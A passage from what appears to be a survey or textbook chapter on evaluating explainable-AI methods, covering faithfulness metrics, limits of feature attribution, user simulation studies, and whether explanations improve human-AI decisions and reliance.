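Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness criterion into three parts. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs the researcher runs the model on. The *assessment rule* determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation rule* combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
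|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at baseline | Predicted drop paired with actual drop | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the selected features | Fall in output | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Selected features alone | Output stays high | Only one comparison |
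| PGI | Noise in the top-ranked features | Change in either direction | Average |

They then construct a model for which a different explanation scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model has four features that are either present or absent, and its output is 20 when all four are present. Removing $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. When only two features remain, the output is 1 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, 7 for $x_2$ and $x_3$, 6 for $x_3$ and $x_4$, and 5 for $x_1$ and $x_4$.

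The table scores three attributions. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12,3,2,1)$ | $x_1, x_2$ | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| $(2,4,3,1)$ | $x_2, x_3$ | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| $(2,1,4,3)$ | $x_3, x_4$ | 28 | 14 | **19** |

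The attribution $(12,3,2,1)$ predicts the effect of every single removal exactly. But $x_1$ has a large effect only when other features are present. With just $x_1$ and $x_2$, the model's output is 1, so this attribution has the worst sufficiency. Keeping just $x_2$ and $x_3$ retains the most output of any pair, so $(2,4,3,1)$ has the best sufficiency. Removing $x_3$ and $x_4$ leaves just $x_1$ and $x_2$, which reduces the output to 1, so $(2,1,4,3)$ has the best comprehensiveness.

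The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output. All the scores are exact, so a larger sample or better software wouldn't change them.

### An incomplete concept or a bad measurement

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but an attribution alone doesn't show what about the model it is meant to describe. A metric has no single correct score to estimate until someone settles whether $(12,3,2,1)$ is a set of predictions, a ranking or a selection of features.

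Other researchers have blamed the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some faithfulness metrics too unreliable for real use. On this view, there is a right answer and some metrics measure it badly.

Both views are right about some cases. A monotonicity score that is 0 for almost every explanation is uninformative for any purpose. In the four-feature model, by contrast, each criterion correctly measures something that a user might want to know. To tell the cases apart, one can fix the question first and then check whether the metrics still disagree. If two metrics are both meant to estimate the effect of removing one feature and they give different results, at least one of them is wrong.

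Shanklin and colleagues' argument also depends on which criteria they include. They consider only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes tests based on retraining or randomisation. This selection partly explains their finding that all eight criteria measure accuracy against the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the network's internal steps would reject that standard, and knowing the explanation's purpose might not settle the dispute.

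### What a rejected borrower needs to know

If the right criterion depends on what an explanation is for, a real use should narrow the choice of criterion. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they reject a credit application. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the decision, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants see where they fell short and correct any errors.

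In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile of someone the lender would approve. Shapley values divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation. They then ask whether the purpose of a notice justifies two of the method's choices.

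The reference profile is the easier one to settle. A notice explains why the lender rejected an application instead of approving it, so the reference should be close to the standard for approval. One method suggested in the official guidance compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their worked example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature. If an applicant earns as much as people who barely qualify but much less than the favourable profile, the notice could misleadingly list low income as a principal reason, even though people with the same income get loans.

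Factors that act together are harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
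| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting just the credit history or just the credit use would help more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

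Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score zero even though together they cause the whole penalty.

The purpose of the notice is therefore a reason to choose a particular kind of reference, but it doesn't fully determine how to handle joint effects. If the lender combined credit history and credit use into one factor, their joint effect of 4 would top the list, but the lender would first have to discover that they interact.

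### A limit on what attributions can reveal

An applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help their application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP can't guarantee a better answer to such questions than random guessing.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases near the input $x$. The user sees only the attribution and uses any rule they like to decide, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises" when the output rises. Sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls" when the output falls. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

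$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The same result holds for any two descriptions of how the output depends on the feature near $x$, such as "changes" and "stays constant".

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
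- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. A black image or an average over the training data normally does.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near $x$ and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, and suppose the user cares about values between 1.5 and 2.5. With only one feature, completeness requires its score to be $f(2) - f(0)$. Between 1.5 and 2.5, one model rises along $f(x) = x$ and another falls along $f(x) = 4 - x$. Both equal 2 at the input. Below 1.5, each model follows a straight line to $-1$ at zero, so both have a score of $2 - (-1) = 3$.

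A user who sees the score 3 can't tell which model produced it. If they guess "falls" with probability $p$, they are right about the falling model with probability $p$ and about the rising model with probability $1 - p$, which always add up to 1. If the value at zero were 2 instead of $-1$, both models would score 0, although the output would still change near the input. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero score doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

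The construction extends to models with many features by making the output depend on only one of them. Linearity then ensures that this feature's score is the same as in the one-feature model.

People do draw conclusions that the theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

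### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't show that every attribution is misleading. If the user knows that the model is a weighted sum, for example, integrated gradients and SHAP give the right answer. Trained networks might also rarely resemble the awkward examples in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues first address this possibility with an average-case result for simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn at random from a bell curve. They prove that at $x = 1$, for a certain range of baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in between 25% and 50% of the models.

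They then train ten networks on each of eight datasets. They take 20 examples per dataset, move one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and record how the output changes. They use attributions to predict whether increasing the feature raises the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients do little better than random guessing. On simple tables of data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME can do better, but on images all the methods are close to guessing.

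The test behind the image results is demanding because it treats single pixels as features, and changing one pixel usually has little effect. Most people use a heatmap to find important regions, and the results don't show that heatmaps fail at that task.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient can always distinguish a feature that clearly affects the output from one that barely does. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes.

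The theorem also doesn't count against using integrated gradients or Shapley values to divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output. In the one-feature example, the score of 3 is exactly that difference, but it is a mistake to use it to predict how the output will change near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a question about a specific change by running the model on the changed input. In the example, the rising model gives 1.8 and 2.2 at the inputs 1.8 and 2.2, while the falling model gives 2.2 and 1.8, so two runs are enough to tell them apart. A lender could do the same for an applicant who asks about a higher income. When many features can change together, the number of combinations grows quickly, so the method requires much more computation, and some combinations may be unlike anything in the training data.

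## Testing whether people can predict the model

People often want explanations to help them predict what a model will do with inputs they can't yet run it on. An engineer, for example, may want to know how a classifier will treat photographs that nobody has taken yet. Forward simulation tests this ability directly. Participants study explanations of some of the model's outputs, then predict its outputs on new inputs. Few papers include such a test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, say that no earlier study had separated the effect of the explanations from what people learn by seeing the outputs alone.

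### How to run the test

A sound study has six steps:

1. Decide how many people to recruit, what to measure and whom to exclude, and publish the plan.
2. Assign people at random to an explanation group or a control group.
3. Show both groups the same inputs with the model's outputs, and show the explanation group the explanations as well.
4. Take all of this material away.
5. Give both groups new inputs, half of which the model gets right and half of which it gets wrong, and have everyone predict the model's output on every one.
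6. Compare the accuracy of the two groups.

The control group matters because people learn a lot from outputs alone. Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test chose between two possible answers and predicted about 70% of outputs correctly before seeing any explanation. Without that baseline, a researcher might have credited the explanations with all 20 percentage points above chance.

Balancing the inputs stops participants from succeeding by giving the true answer instead of the model's. One of the models in that study classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. Someone who judged every review correctly and ignored the explanations would match the model on about 81% of an ordinary sample but only 50% of a balanced one. However, a balanced score doesn't describe everyday use. A participant who predicts 80% of the model's correct outputs and 40%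 of its wrong ones scores 60% on a balanced test but would score about 72% on ordinary reviews, so a study should report the scores for correct and wrong outputs separately.

Explanations that reveal the model's output have to be removed before the test. The LIME explanations in this study listed the model's predicted output next to the word scores. Even if an explanation leaves out the output, a participant may be able to work it out. For the model $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, they could add up the Shapley values $(3,1,1)$ to get the output, 5, without learning anything about how the model works. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the task showed people an explanation for the same input whose output they had to predict. Hase and Bansal instead explained one set of inputs and tested people on another.

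Participants also had to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method that produced accurate rules for only a few inputs would look better than it is.

The sample size depends on how small an improvement the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the control group predicts 65% of outputs correctly, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. If all answers are independent, this takes about 325 answers per group, or 21 people answering 16 questions each. But one person's answers are usually correlated, and a correlation of only 0.1 raises the number to about 51 people per group. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 takes roughly four times as many people.

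Even in a careful design, the explanation group has more to read, so some of its advantage may come from studying the examples for longer. Taking the material away also makes the task partly a memory test. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned, so a method that shows no benefit in such a test might still help someone who can refer back to the explanations.

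### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual simulation puts less strain on memory. Participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict what the model will do with an edited version of the input. The explanation can stay on the screen because it concerns the original input. An explanation of the edited input would have to stay hidden, as would any explanation that uses the same edit as an example. About half of the edits should change the output, or participants could do well by always answering "no change".

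The choice of edits can favour one kind of explanation, just as the choice of perturbation does for infidelity. Suppose a lender approves applicants when $3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ is at least 4, and the edit sets $x_2$ to zero for an applicant at $(1,1,1)$. Someone using Shapley values would wrongly predict approval, while someone using gradient times input would correctly predict rejection. Edits that set $x_2$ and $x_3$ to zero together would favour Shapley values instead. Researchers should therefore choose edits that users would ask about.

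### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three people and tested ten of the others a second time, with a different dataset and method. This gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. Besides the film reviews, they used census records from which a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

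The study compared five explanation methods. LIME scored five features of the input. Anchor gave a rule, such as that a positive output is very likely when a certain word is present. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set, and the decision boundary method edited the input step by step until the output changed. The fifth method, a composite, combined the other four.

Each participant served as their own control. In the forward test, they saw 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, saw the same 16 examples with explanations, and then made the predictions again. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by dataset and then by type of test. Bold marks the results with $p < 0.05$.

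| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The results aren't independent, because the columns group the same answers in two ways, but neither of the significant results ($p = 0.014$ and $p = 0.032$) would remain so after a standard correction for 20 tests. The prototype result also concerns a different model, because the prototype method replaces the ordinary classifier with its own network.

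The study was too small to show that the other methods have no effect. Its 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the composite's true effect on film reviews could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants also saw the examples a second time and answered the same questions again. A control group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have shown how much participants improved from practice alone.

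One test item shows that an accurate explanation can fail to help people predict the model. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version began "A teary film" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. Anchor's rule for the original depended on "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited version. LIME gave tiny scores to five words, including the three that changed, which suggested that the edit wouldn't matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

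### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

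The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. It stayed on the screen during the test, so participants could calculate a price of $630,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 540 square feet. The test therefore measures whether people can use a formula in front of them, but not what they have learned. That makes it a reasonable test for a scoring sheet that a worker carries around.

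The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who each saw ten apartments in training and twelve in the test. The researchers used a pilot to set the sample size, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups did. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The difference was about 1.0 in a repeat with 750 people and lower apartment prices.

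Showing people the eight-feature formula had the opposite effect, even though it is a complete and faithful account of the model. That group guessed the model's predictions worse than any other group, including people shown no explanation. The gap was about 0.6 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the data, but it appeared in both experiments.

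A pilot for the third experiment unintentionally produced evidence of learning. Participants had to estimate each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula with earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's predictions, which suggests that they had learned the formula. The researchers wanted first estimates that the model hadn't influenced, so they redesigned the experiment to prevent this.

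Being able to predict the model didn't change how people used it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a two-feature model with its formula followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula.

Seeing the model's formula could make people worse at correcting its errors on unusual apartments. The model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, at about $1.5 million. The estimates of people who could see the formula stayed closer to this figure than those of people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model.

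Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, half saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't. With the warning, this gap disappeared for one apartment and roughly halved for another. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since telling everyone about the problem would narrow the gap whatever had caused it. All four experiments also reused a small set of apartments and one very simple model, so the effect could differ for other apartments or models.

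### Four heatmaps and one right answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. One study cost only $70, so expense is a weak reason not to test with people. The studies compared Grad-CAM's explanations with those of three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet compares regions with stored patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree does this in a series of yes-or-no steps.

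In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four explanations, each for a different class, and picked the class they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names and used photographs of bird species, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also picked the class they thought the model had chosen, which is a form of simulation with the explanations in view. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

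With Grad-CAM, participants identified the model's choice 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong, so the heatmaps contain some information about which class the model chose. BagNet's results were worse, at 50% and 30%, even though its explanations reveal the answer by design, since the model always chooses the class whose heatmap has the most evidence. Participants only had to find the reddest of four pictures, and mostly couldn't when the model was wrong. Hiding an explanation during the test guards against people reading the answer off it, but some explanations are so hard to compare that people can't read the answer off them even when they are shown.

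In a separate task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. The table gives the results for birds.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage people to trust predictions, including wrong ones. The table shows that people believed most of the wrong predictions, but it can't establish that the explanations caused this, because no group judged predictions without them. The researchers left that group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging. With 50 people per study, each average is also uncertain by up to about 10 points, so the gap for Grad-CAM could be due to chance.

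The prototype results need more caution. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and grouped the patches by class, although many of these models don't reach decisions that way. Kim's team simplified the displays after the full ProtoTree, with 511 decision points, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Their results therefore apply to the simplified versions, though the full ones would probably not have been easier to use.

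### What ratings measure

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing them. All three projects did both, and people's answers were poor predictors of their test results.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On the income records, the composite method was rated 5.1, second only to LIME, but it raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model by only 0.3 points. Across 640 answers about film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may still be weakly linked to accuracy, but a strong link is unlikely.

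Participants in the first apartment experiment rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale when they could see the two-feature formula, but they followed its predictions no more closely. In HIVE, people rated their own understanding at 3.7 out of 5 after reading about the method and 3.8 after the task. The rating fell to 3.5 when they learned how they had scored. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

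Ratings of trust can change a lot without any test of understanding. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study with Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read neither. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

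These large changes are good evidence that explaining an AI system makes people say they trust it more. They are not evidence that participants understood the system, since the release doesn't mention asking them what it would recommend in another case. Participants also couldn't check whether the explanation was true. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust, and a fluent but false explanation might make people feel just as respected. Adding a group that reads a false explanation would show how much the truth of the explanation matters.

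The cases were also imaginary. Nobody had lost money or custody of a child, so stated intentions may not match what real litigants do. Even if they do match, fewer appeals would be good only when the original decisions were sound, because courts use appeals to correct their mistakes.

Trust ratings also depend on whether people get what they want. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI systems that allocate resources. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of how fair and trustworthy they found the system. The court study avoided this problem by giving everyone an unfavourable result.

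Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences. They sorted the measures into trust, understanding, usability and the performance of people working with AI. They found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested that understanding.

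Their classification lists 31 papers that measured trust, 22 that measured how well people felt they understood, and 25 that tested understanding objectively, for instance by forward simulation. Only nine papers measured both felt and tested understanding, so a single paper seldom allows a direct comparison of the two. Rong and colleagues also report that explanations had no positive effects on how fair people thought a system was, whereas the court study found that explanations worked largely by making the process seem fairer. Ratings of fairness may therefore depend heavily on the setting.

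### Whom to recruit

Ma (2024) points out in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the effect of an explanation depends on the knowledge, role and goals of the person receiving it. Researchers should therefore recruit the kind of people who will use the explanation, or at least report how their participants differ from those users.

Lay people are the right participants for testing a notice to rejected borrowers, but they are a poor substitute for doctors or engineers when the explanations are meant for those experts. Hase and Bansal needed students with some technical training because the explanations they tested used conditional probabilities. Their results may therefore overstate how much these explanations would help the general public, who could find them unreadable.

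HIVE used bird species because most people can't tell them apart, which forced participants to rely on the explanations. An ornithologist would recognise many of the birds and might name the true species instead of the model's choice. With expert participants, it is even more important to balance correct and wrong outputs and to include a control group with the same expertise. Kim and colleagues accept that HIVE's set-up is far from real use and say that an ideal evaluation would involve experts or actual users.

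Developers may see thousands of a model's outputs, so a test with a long learning phase followed by new cases suits them. A borrower sees only one decision, so in a more realistic test for borrowers, participants would read one decision with its explanation and predict whether correcting a particular entry in the application would change the result.

Most of the studies that Ma surveyed in 2022 used simple models, and few tested explanations of complex networks on people without technical training. The largest study above also used a simple model, a formula with at most eight features. Its finding that a short formula helps people predict a model can't be extended to heatmaps of a deep network, because there is no such formula to show.

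## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

People who saw the short formula for apartment prices learned to predict the model's estimates, but they didn't use its advice any differently from people who hadn't seen the formula. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers therefore need to let people make the decisions and count their mistakes.

### The standard experiment

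The full design compares accuracy on the same cases under four conditions:

- the person alone
- the model alone
- the person with the model's answer
- the person with the model's answer and an explanation

Only the difference between the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. A study that compares people who have explanations with people who have no help cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the model's answer. The model-alone condition needs no participants and shows whether involving a person was worthwhile. A team of a person and a model is *complementary* if it performs better than either the person or the model alone.

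*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed earlier studies that had reported better decisions with explanations. In almost all of them, the model alone did better than people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The apartment experiments had the same pattern, with an average error of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. When the model is this much better than people, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation.

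### Reliance in a hundred cases

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because there are only two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Someone who accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones accepts 76 right answers and rejects 1 wrong one. That makes 77 correct decisions, fewer than the model's 80. Someone who accepts 95% of the right answers but only 60% of the wrong ones accepts the same 76 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, which makes 84 correct decisions.

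Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, so it is 95% for the first person and 60% for the second. Underreliance is the share of right advice that a person rejects, which is 5% for both. If the model's accuracy is $a$, overreliance is $o$ and underreliance is $u$, the accuracy of the team on a yes-or-no task is

$$a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

The team beats the model only if the person catches more errors than they introduce, or $(1-a)(1-o) > au$. With 5% underreliance, the person rejects four right answers in the example and must catch at least five of the 20 errors. This gets harder as models improve. If the model were right on 95 cases, a person with the same underreliance would reject 4.75 right answers on average and would have to catch all five errors for the team to beat the model.

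An explanation can change reliance without changing accuracy. Suppose the second person sees explanations and accepts 78 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Underreliance falls from 5% to 2.5% and overreliance rises from 60% to 70%, but the number of correct decisions is still 84. A study that reported only accuracy would miss both changes, and one that reported only overreliance would find harm, so studies should report both kinds of reliance.

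*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment. The experimental conditions, some of which included written explanations, changed how often people followed the AI's advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Measuring overreliance also takes many participants, because only the cases with wrong advice count. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 390 pieces of wrong advice per group. If each participant sees 20 cases and the model is wrong on four, each group needs about 97 people, and more if each person's decisions tend to be alike.

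### Beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment to give teams a chance of beating the model. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. It was 84% accurate at judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and 65% accurate on logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. On the reviews, workers earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

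The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. This is a stricter baseline than the answer alone, since most models can easily supply a confidence score. For the reviews, other groups also saw highlighted words that LIME selected or phrases that a person chose. For the logic questions, they saw short arguments written by a person.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. On all three tasks, people working with the model were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. The beer result is precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely. The reported spread implies a 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect from a loss of about 2.5 percentage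 points to a gain of less than 1.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. But on the book reviews, when the model was wrong, people with explanations were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and that participants learned to be wary of it.

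They also tried to make explanations less one-sided. An adaptive version explained only the model's answer when the model was confident, but added the case for the second most likely answer when it was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be partly because a reader who doubts the model still has to find the right answer. The adaptive version also gave no warning about mistakes the model made with high confidence.

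Replacing LIME's highlights with highlights chosen by a person did not improve accuracy on the reviews either, so the poor quality of automatic explanations is unlikely to be the whole problem. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of people said the AI's help was useful when it included adaptive explanations by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence.

### When checking is cheap

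In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that experiments like this one test explanations where they are least likely to help. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people may not bother to check the argument. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

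They tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The table shows the results for overreliance in four of their five studies.

| Change | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route added, easy or medium maze | No clear change |
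| Highlighted route added, hard maze | Fell |
| Route given in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted | Rose to about the level without an explanation |
| Route turns blue after it crosses a wall | Fell to 0% |
| Pay per correct hard maze raised from $0.01 to $0.50 | Fell |

The fifth study estimated how much money explanations were worth to participants, who valued them more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

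These results fit the theory well, except that the highlighted route didn't help on medium mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted it would help too. The 0% figure is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers.

A bigger limitation is that a highlighted route is much easier to check than most explanations of neural networks. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, even if the route isn't faithful to the AI's reasoning. The maze studies didn't even use a real AI. A heatmap doesn't let people check an answer in this way. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf", for example, a heatmap on the animal's face is compatible with either label. The maze studies therefore show that people will use evidence that lets them check an answer easily, but not that learning how a model works improves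 their decisions.

### Pooling the experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

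Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task, how the work is divided, and how well the person and the AI perform alone. The team tended to beat both when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). They give the example of two tasks from one study in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81% and the team 90% at classifying bird photographs, compared with 55% and 69% at detecting fake hotel reviews. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

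The finding on explanations is weaker evidence than it seems because the analysis compares results from conditions with and without explanations, which often come from different experiments with different tasks, models and participants. Almost all of the variation in the results reflected real differences of this kind rather than chance, and such differences could easily hide a modest effect of explanations. A more direct analysis would take each experiment that randomly assigned people to see the answer with or without an explanation, calculate the difference in results between the two conditions, and pool those differences.

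*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants no chance to learn, since only ten had a condition in which people were told the correct answer after each case. In results with explanations but no such feedback, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g = -0.31$, interval −0.48 to −0.11). In results with both explanations and feedback, teams did better on average ($g = 0.30$, interval −0.18 to 0.48), but there were only 24 such results and the interval includes zero.

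The idea is plausible, because someone who never learns when the AI was wrong can't learn which explanations to distrust. But Berger and colleagues point out that none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The review experiments by Bansal and colleagues also count against a simple version of the idea. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations. Feedback might be what helps, with or without an explanation. Testing this requires an experiment that varies both feedback and explanations, and the result would apply only where feedback is available. A lender, for example, never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

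### Written reasons or a stated probability

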